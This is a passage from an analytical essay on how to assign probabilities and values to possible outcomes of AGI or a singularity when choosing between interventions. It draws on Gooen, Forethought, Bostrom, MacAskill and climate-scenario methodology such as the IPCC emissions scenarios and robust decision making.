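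A second objection changed the result much more. Gooen had discounted the future, counting happiness for less the later it came, and another reader thought he shouldn't be certain that a selfish person would do this. Gooen agreed there was at least a 1% chance that such a person, on reflection, would hardly discount at all. Adding this possibility raised the expected value from 420 QALYs to 100 million. Practically all of the new total comes from the 1% case, which must therefore be worth about 10 billion QALYs. Gooen found it "kind of alarming" that something so minor could matter so much, and concluded that he should report ranges more than averages.

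The change can also reverse practical advice. Suppose a person's year of hard work on AI safety raises the probability of a good outcome by one in a million (an invented figure). If the outcome is worth 1,000 QALYs to that person, the work gains them about nine hours of life. The results of Gooen's original model suggested that selfish people might be best off not worrying about AI risk. If the outcome is worth 100 million QALYs, the same work gains them a century.

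The model's most serious limitation is that it has no baseline. Because death counts as 0, the model leaves out the years a person would have lived without AGI. A selfish person therefore can't use the result to decide whether to want AGI, though they may be able to use it to compare ways of preparing for AGI.

### Utopia and doom

An online forum post for utilitarians used a different set of three outcomes. In the first, humanity dies out, which is worth 0. In the second, a superintelligence follows ordinary human values, and people settle every reachable galaxy, with 10 billion happy humans around each star. In the third, a superintelligence uses all available energy to produce happy experiences, creating at least 10¹⁵ times as much happiness as the second. The author called the second outcome mediocre and concluded that utilitarians should focus more on the probability of the third.

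The enormous ratio has little effect on which option is better. If flourishing were worth 10¹⁵ in the earlier example instead of 100, option A would be better when q exceeded 0.60 instead of 0.59. Both options gain almost entirely by making flourishing more likely, so raising its value increases both gains in nearly the same proportion. The break-even value of q stays close to the probability of survival. For a utilitarian who thinks that survival is likely but that utopia is unlikely even if we survive, adding a point to q is already the better choice at a ratio of 100. The argument still depends on q being about as easy to raise as the probability of survival.

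The best objection was that the list left out AIs with mixed values. Such an AI might devote half of the accessible universe to happiness, half to something else, and a few planets to people with modest wants. A utilitarian would consider that future about half as good as the best one. If a fully utilitarian AI has a 1% chance and a mixed one has a 5% chance (both figures are invented), the mixed one contributes 2.5 times as much expected value.

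The author accepted this and revised the framework so that the goal was to raise the expected share of utilitarian values in an aligned AI. Others doubted that a mixed AI was likely, because a system that optimises strongly for anything other than happiness will usually produce very little of it. The reader who had raised the objection became less sure which kind of AI mattered more.

Some readers instead rejected the argument's values. Many people would hate a universe made up entirely of happy brains, without nature or anything to strive for, and would think the "mediocre" future was wonderful. One reader compared the advice to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. If every moral and religious group worked towards its own utopia and left others to prevent extinction, humanity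 might die out. A calculation that holds other people's behaviour fixed can't include that risk.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essays, makes a similar comparison with two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible" future. A best feasible future is one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.

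The law of total probability gives the expected value of the future as S × F, plus (1 − S) times the expected value without survival. The second part is close to zero by definition, because a future counts as a failure to survive if its value is locked within 0.1 percentage points of zero. What remains is

expected value ≈ S × F

Humanity would also have to survive later centuries. Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the probability of that, so this probability multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

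Adding a percentage point to S gains 0.01 × F, and adding one to F gains 0.01 × S, so it is better to add a point to the lower factor. This is nearly the same condition as in the survival example. With S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to MacAskill's views, adding one point to F gains as much as adding eight to S.

Forethought prefers to compare the gains from closing the same fraction of each gap. Preventing every catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of a best feasible future. Perfecting every surviving future would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much.

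| S | F | Value of one point of F, in points of S | Value of closing the gap in F, relative to closing the gap in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The ratios in the last column are larger because closing the same fraction of each gap adds different numbers of points to F and S. In the bottom row, closing 1% of each gap adds 0.99 points to F but only 0.01 to S. The comparison is useful for choosing between grants only if those two changes are about equally hard to achieve.

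Forethought estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger than the problem of survival, and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Most people don't want to die, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious. At the official American figure of about $10 million per life, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to the United States. There is no comparable demand for making good use of distant galaxies.

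By Forethought's own account, the weakest part of its case is whether anyone can raise F. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems and rules for settling space need laws, and often treaties. Superintelligence may also arrive before a new field of research has time to develop. With S at 80% and F at 10%, work on survival would be the better choice if a percentage point of F were more than eight times as hard to gain as a percentage point of S.

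Other critics think that survival is much less likely than 80%. MacAskill replied in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that if F is 10% or less, the argument holds as long as existential risk is below 90%, but gets much weaker as the risk rises. With a risk of 80% and F at 10%, a point of F is worth only two points of S, and closing the gap in F is worth 2.25 times as much as closing the gap in S.

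One correction favours work on flourishing, because a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly run and so may not go on to do well. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and F at 1%. Average F is 10%, but 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average F among rescued worlds is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Rescuing a world is worth only about a fifth of what the overall average suggests. A donor considering option A should therefore use the value of q in the worlds that A would save.

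Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. If it turns out that computers can do far more with the same hardware, AI will become dangerous sooner, but the best possible future will also be better. A world saved from AI takeover would then be worth more than average. Forethought finds this argument less convincing because it isn't clear how strong either connection is.

Extinction might not be worth 0 either. Forethought thinks that if humans alone died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. It also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. Suppose these possibilities gave extinction a value of 5 in the earlier example. At q = 0.1, with no terrible futures, the gain from option A would fall from 0.109 to 0.059, while the gain from B would stay the same.

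Longtermists seem to be moving toward MacAskill's view. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says they now give much more attention to AI risks other than extinction. She suggests they may have shifted partly because alignment looks more promising than it did, AI is progressing quickly and people worry about how the United States is governed. But she also finds social explanations plausible, so she isn't sure how far the shift should change anyone's mind.

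### When to launch superintelligence

A calculation that counts only people who are alive today can give very different advice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, began by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, better medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

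(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the value of success. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk of failure falls over time as safety research progresses. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. With his formula and a starting risk of 50%, the following delays maximise life expectancy.

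| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The best delay is longest in the middle of the table, where safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a delay of a few years is enough.

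In later models, Bostrom adds discounting, risk aversion, safety tests and the possibility that safety research speeds up once people can study a finished AGI. In these models, the best option is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to secret military projects, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

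The main objection concerns whose lives to count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more. From humanity's standpoint, ordinary deaths don't make extinction more likely, so the only downside of waiting is the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year (an invented figure), and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest with a delay of about 64 years, which leaves a 1.9% risk at launch. For people alive today, the same forecasts gave a delay of less than nine years and a risk of 32%.

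Another objection is that the calculation doesn't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader pointed out that killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then be at the limit of what the simple model allows, though it would horrify nearly everyone. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, since the survivors of a massacre could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows when life expectancy rises and doesn't show which risks are acceptable.

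Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he is 65. A critic on LessWrong predicted that people would cite the paper's result to support acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one component of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately.

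### Giving more weight to suffering

Bostrom's model assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living, so it leaves out people who survive in misery. Suppose that in a share r of the futures where people live for 1,400 years, each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good. Quality-adjusted life expectancy is then (1 − x) × (1 − 2r) × 1,400. Gooen's odds of good and bad lives imply that r is about 0.39, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 87%. If a bad year counts ten times as much as a good one, no risk is acceptable once r passes 1/11, or about 9%.

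Many writers think suffering should count for more than happiness, or that vast suffering is quite likely. One of MacAskill's readers called vast suffering almost the default outcome, because people might mistreat digital minds and spread wild animals through space. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate on whether to work on survival or on better futures (*Discussion Thread*), a participant thought avoiding extinction would be bad if humanity never improved morally. If people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock, the future could be much worse than nothing.

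MacAskill includes such futures under flourishing and doesn't consider them the main problem. In draft work, he estimates that suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. In the survival example with q = 0.1, this weighting greatly changes how many terrible futures it takes for option A to do harm.

| Weight on suffering | Value of a terrible future | Option A does harm if terrible futures exceed |
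|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10.8% of survival |
| 4 | −400 | 2.7% |
| 10 | −1,000 | 1.1% |
| 100 | −10,000 | 0.11% |

Nobody can reliably distinguish a conditional probability of 1% from one of 3%, so a donor who accepts MacAskill's weights may not know whether option A does any good. The correction for rescued worlds adds to this uncertainty, since a world that barely avoids catastrophe may also be more likely to turn out terribly. MacAskill accepts that, on some moral views, preventing a catastrophe could be bad even if the future is good on average.

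A donor who is unsure how much weight to give suffering can't just average the possible weights, because the result depends on whether the value of happiness or of suffering is held fixed. Suppose they think it equally likely that suffering matters as much as happiness and that it matters 100 times as much. If they fix the value of happiness at 1, the average weight on suffering is 50.5. If they fix the value of suffering at 1, happiness is worth either 1 or 0.01, which averages 0.505, so suffering matters only about twice as much. Option A does harm when terrible futures make up more than 0.2% of the probability of survival on the first calculation, and more than 5.5% on the second. Neither moral view determines which value to fix.

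Defenders of survival point out that people and animals usually want to go on living even when they might suffer terribly. A common reply is that evolution would have given them that desire whether or not their lives were worth living. But evolution also produced their intense aversion to pain, so this reply casts equal doubt on the intuition that suffering matters most. MacAskill also expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones.

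Even writers who doubt that survival is good on balance generally don't recommend making extinction more likely. Trying to do so could cause other catastrophes without ending humanity, and it would set them against nearly everyone else. It makes more sense to look for projects that people with different values can support. Option C, which makes terrible futures mediocre, gains at least 0.606 at every weight in the table, and its gain doesn't depend on q. But it is hard to find a real project that does this. MacAskill notes that many people who work on preventing vast suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about which actions would help.

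## Choosing how many scenarios to keep

An analyst with a short list has to average over futures that differ enormously in value, but most of the probabilities in a long list are noise. In the survival example, option A adds a percentage point to the probability of survival, and option B adds one to q, the probability that survivors flourish. If the list contained only extinction and survival, B would look worthless. If it contained fifty kinds of survival, the donor would need 49 conditional probabilities, and someone who can't tell a 1% share of terrible futures from a 3% share is unlikely to estimate the other shares any better.

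People also ignore most of a long list of scenarios. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, found that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change produced six scenarios in 1992, but nearly all later analyses used only one or two. The panel published 40 in 2000, and most later analyses used two or three. Many scenario developers also avoid an odd number of scenarios, because readers given a high, a middle and a low one tend to pick the middle one and treat it as a confident forecast.

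### Splitting and merging

An analyst can start with two or three broad categories and split one only if its parts differ in value enough that the split could change which option comes first. To check this, the analyst can assume that the whole category has the value of its best part, and then that it has the value of its worst. If the same option comes first both times, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how likely each part is. This test works only for options that move probability into or out of the category. If an option changes the relative probabilities of the parts, the analyst has to split the category.

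B changes the mix of futures inside survival, so the donor has to separate flourishing futures (worth 100) from mediocre ones (worth 1). Whether the donor also needs to separate terrible futures (worth −100) from mediocre ones depends on the options. Terrible futures only lower the gain from A, so they can't put A first if B is already ahead. In that case, a donor choosing only between A and B can group terrible and mediocre futures together. The donor does need the split if keeping the money is a third option, because A does harm when terrible futures are common enough. The donor also needs it to evaluate option C, which turns terrible futures into mediocre ones.

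The donor can merge categories and use the same average value for every option if the categories have equal values, or if no option changes the ratio of their probabilities. The earlier list with three levels of control, three of wellbeing and four routes had 36 categories. If every option affects the four routes alike, the donor can merge them and keep nine categories. If the donor also thinks that control matters only through its effect on wellbeing, the three levels of wellbeing are enough.

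The analyst can stop splitting scenarios when further splits no longer change the ranking. It is better to begin with the split most likely to reverse the ranking, because surviving several trivial splits proves little. Writing down the candidate splits in advance also makes it harder to stop as soon as a favored scenario ranks first. Because splitting a category tends to inflate its total probability, the analyst should fix the total before dividing it.

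Some categories are worth keeping even if they are very unlikely. *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that safety regulators and military planners routinely consider dangers with a probability far below 1%. It also describes how, in 2002, a planning office in the US Department of Defense asked the consulting firm Global Business Network to imagine the security effects of abrupt climate change. In the resulting scenario, Europe cooled by 6°F by 2020 and shortages created 400 million migrants. The consultants acknowledged that the scenario pushed the limits of plausibility, but they didn't say how likely it was. After they published it in 2004, newspapers presented it as a secret warning that the government had suppressed. Even a rough label such as "well below 1%" would have made it harder to present the scenario that way.

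### Ranges

Many estimates don't need a single number and can be given as a range, called an imprecise probability. *Review of risk and uncertainty concepts for climate change assessments* (Ha-Duong, 2012) illustrates this with a bag of 100 marbles, of which between 30 and 50 are black. The probability of drawing a black one is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the available information doesn't narrow it further. Betting can also reveal a range. Someone who buys a ticket for a 100-euro prize at 30 euros and sells it at 50 has shown only that they put the chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.5.

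Even a wide range can be enough to decide a comparison. Suppose q is between 0.1 and 0.5, and r, the share of survival outcomes that are terrible, is between 0 and 0.12.

| Probability of survival | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.012 to 0.505 | 0.594 | B throughout |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.012 to 0.505 | 0.396 to 0.792 | Depends on the numbers |

In the first row the donor can choose B without knowing whether flourishing is rare or as likely as not. In the second row the ranking is no longer certain, but the overlap makes the choice look more open than it is, because both gains depend on the same unknown future. If p is the probability of survival, A is better only when

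1 + 99q − 101r > 99p

Within these ranges, that requires p below about 0.51 and q above about 0.39. The donor therefore needs to ask only whether a future with poor odds of survival but good odds of flourishing is a serious possibility.

The example assumes that a point of survival and a point of q cost the same. If the money for one point of q could buy 1.2 points of survival, A would be better even in the first row when q is 0.5 and r is 0, so costs need a range as well.

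Climate researchers have reached firm conclusions this way. Ha-Duong reports that Kriegler used imprecise probabilities in a 2005 model and still found it very unlikely that warming this century would stay below 2°C without new policies. Similarly, Granger Morgan's priorities for climate assessment include using bounding analysis to limit the possible answers when perfect understanding is out of reach.

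### Using best guesses anyway

When the ranking does depend on the numbers, a donor can still make a best guess at each one and choose the option with the higher expected value. The donor has to give the money to something, and any choice implies some view about q. Soares defended his off-the-cuff odds for the value of the future by arguing that readers learn more from unstable numbers than from words such as "likely". A critic in an online discussion called estimates of this kind fan fiction, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Another reader answered that people use such numbers to tell others how strongly they believe something, not to measure the world.

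The best reply is that people may misuse the numbers. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warn in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true indicator of what will happen. They also expect decision-makers to find experts most credible when the experts' figures fit their own values and priorities.

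Best guesses can also make a close call look decisive. If the donor guesses 45% for both survival and q, with no terrible futures, A gains 0.456 and B gains 0.446. If the donor lowers q to 40%, A gains 0.406 and B is better. Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk moved by more than five percentage points with his mood, so a donor who reports only "A is better" leaves out the most useful part of the result, which is that a five-point change in q reverses it.

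### Accepting that some options have no ranking

Another approach is to keep the whole range and prefer one option only if it does better at every point within it. With survival between 0.4 and 0.8, neither A nor B does better at every point. They aren't equally good either, because a small bonus would break a tie, and adding 0.01 to the gain from A still leaves B ahead in most of the range and A ahead in one corner.

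The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this kind of situation complex cluelessness, in which a person has some reasons to expect one option to do more good, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no principled way to weigh them. In simple cluelessness, by contrast, an act's unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about the ethics of long-run consequences, adds the problem of unawareness, which is that we can't picture many of the consequences of our actions. He argues that this often makes the expected values of our actions too imprecise for us to tell which action is better overall.

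Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, trace these problems to two assumptions in standard methods. The first is that a single probability or distribution can represent a person's uncertainty, and the second is that the person knows all the possible outcomes beforehand. Using ranges instead of single probabilities relaxes only the first.

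The survival example shows how much the second can matter. Suppose 10% of surviving futures are of kinds nobody has listed, with an average value anywhere between −100 and 100. If 10% of the listed ones flourish and the rest are mediocre, the gain from A, which was 0.109, could now be anywhere between −0.002 and 0.198, so the donor can't be sure that A does any good.

One objection to this approach is that the ends of a range are as hard to defend as a single number. If the donor had started the range for survival at 0.52 instead of 0.4, B would have won outright. The approach also gives no advice in the cases where people most want it. If it leaves every choice with long-run effects unranked, a careless choice is as permissible as a careful one. A defender can answer that inventing a ranking wouldn't help, and that people may still choose on other grounds, such as a promise or the effects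 on people alive today. That answer is reasonable for an individual donor, but a foundation whose only purpose is to improve the long-run future has no other grounds.

### Doing without probabilities

Scenario planning, which the oil company Shell helped to develop, avoids numerical probabilities. Planners pick a few underlying uncertainties, choose two or three ways each could turn out, and write a detailed story for each combination they want to explore. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a current scenario set for policy-makers. Its five scenarios depend mainly on whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

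In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In one ending, investors lose interest but useful products keep spreading. In the other, a company's last enormous training run succeeds after all, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers use altered copies to attack businesses and local governments. The Centre wants policy-makers to test their plans against such futures. If a cybersecurity budget is worthwhile in all ten endings, they can justify it without knowing how likely each ending is.

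A policy that does well in eight endings and badly in two is hard to assess without probabilities, because the policy-maker has to judge whether the two are likely enough to matter. Evidence is also hard to use without probabilities. For example, Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress counts against "Plateau", but readers can't lower that scenario's probability if they never gave it one.

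Robust decision making is a more mathematical approach. Lempert and colleagues recommend it under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how a system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the results. An analyst uses a computer to generate many plausible futures and tests each strategy in them. The analyst then looks for what the failures of a promising strategy have in common and whether a cheap hedge would prevent them. The analyst considers probabilities last, working out how likely those failures would have to be to justify a different strategy. In one study of near-term emissions cuts, the best choice depended mainly on the chances of severe climate damage and of highly variable climate, and hardly at all on the other uncertainties considered.

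For the donor in the second row of the table, B is the more robust choice because it can fall short of the better option by at most 0.109, while A can fall short by as much as 0.804. If gains are proportional to spending, moving about 12% of the money from B to A would lower the largest possible shortfall from 0.109 to 0.096.

However, these shortfalls come from the most extreme combinations of numbers. The donor has given the combination with the largest shortfall as much influence as one that seems a hundred times more likely. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is in many respects more subjective than starting with probabilities, since analysts choose the models, ranges and strategies. They also say probabilities are probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge. There may be few ways to hedge against an irreversible singularity, and nobody has a tested model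 for generating its possible outcomes.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The closest precedent is the dispute over the 40 emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. Six teams of modellers based them on four stories about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC's *The Main Characteristics of the Four SRES Storylines* calls all 40 "equally valid" and gives none a probability. The IPCC also warned that the number of scenarios with a particular result didn't show how likely that result was.

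The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), he argued that people first had to assess how likely global warming was. Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied with Grubler two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that researchers should study all the possible outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

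Schneider later set out his case more fully with Janica Lane in *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (Schneider and Lane, 2006). They defined risk as probability times consequence, so a government that knows only the consequences can't manage the risk. They accepted that any probabilities would be subjective, and proposed that scientists say so, state how confident they are and explain why.

Wigley and Raper (2001) supplied the missing probabilities by treating 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C for warming by 2100. But the result of equal weighting depends on how the scenarios are grouped. The IPCC had split one of its four families, A1, into three groups by energy technology and kept each of the others as one group. A1 therefore has a probability of 25% if the four families are weighted equally, and 50% if the six groups are.

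*Global-Change Scenarios* reviews the main objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios. One is that detailed stories have no clear boundaries, so it's hard to tell what a probability would apply to. The report suggests treating each story as a "thick slice" of the future that includes everything closer to it than to the other stories. It also accepts that numerical probabilities may have a reasonable basis when the scenarios form a partition, meaning they exclude each other and cover every possibility.

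Another objection is that a forecast can change what people do and so make itself false. The report argues that scenarios without probabilities can also influence people, and that the effect on global emissions would matter only if readers had a great deal of control over emissions. This objection is stronger for AI, because a few companies and governments that read such forecasts could change the outcome. A third objection is that human choices are too unpredictable. Forecasters can allow for that by widening their ranges, but the report leaves open whether the results would still be useful.

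It concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios mainly project one quantity and weakest when they are complex stories. Probabilities also become more useful as the audience grows, since scenario writers can't explain their assumptions to every reader. Lists of singularity outcomes consist mostly of stories but are open to any reader, so it makes sense to give probabilities to a few broad categories and use the detailed stories as illustrations.

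The climate dispute has never fully ended. IPCC (2007) described both positions and called the weighting of different futures "a matter of considerable debate". In 2025 there was still demand for guidance such as EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*.

### What a published estimate should state

Readers will weight the outcomes themselves if the authors don't, so a published estimate should include enough information for them to check and adapt it. This example uses invented figures.

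| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Partition | Humans die out, survivors flourish, survivors live in a mediocre world, survivors live in a terrible world, or anything else |
| Date | Estimate made in October 2026, about the state of the world in 2200 |
| Conditions | A singularity happens before 2100, and governments adopt no new limits on AI |
| Ranges, in the same order | 15–50%, 5–40%, 20–60%, 0–7% |
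| Catch-all | 5–15% |

The conditions should include any policies the forecaster takes for granted. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns against assuming strict emissions cuts and then using the resulting mild scenarios to argue that strict cuts are unnecessary. Similarly, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 2% on the assumption that governments will regulate AI strictly. A legislator who cited the 2% as a reason not to regulate would be removing the condition that made the estimate low.

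The ranges, including the catch-all's, must also allow a set of probabilities that sums to 100%. This requires the low ends to sum to no more than 100% and the high ends to at least 100%. In the table, they sum to 45% and 172%. The authors should also publish the conditional estimates behind the ranges, because a donor comparing A with B needs the probability of flourishing given survival.

Schneider and Lane would add a statement of confidence to each probability. Kandlikar and colleagues object that the two can contradict each other. Someone who announces a 99% chance of rain but has very low confidence in that figure confuses people, since nobody can be nearly certain of something they barely understand. A range avoids this problem because its width shows how unsure the forecaster is. Kandlikar and colleagues also cite evidence that people put more trust in vague assessments that experts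 agree on than in precise ones that conflict. But if forecasters disagree as widely as the two camps in the adversarial collaboration did, they should publish separate ranges, because a joint one would make the disagreement look like shared doubt.

The catch-all needs its own line and a note on how the authors chose its probability. In the example, it might cover a future in which people merge with machines so gradually that nobody can say whether humans survived.
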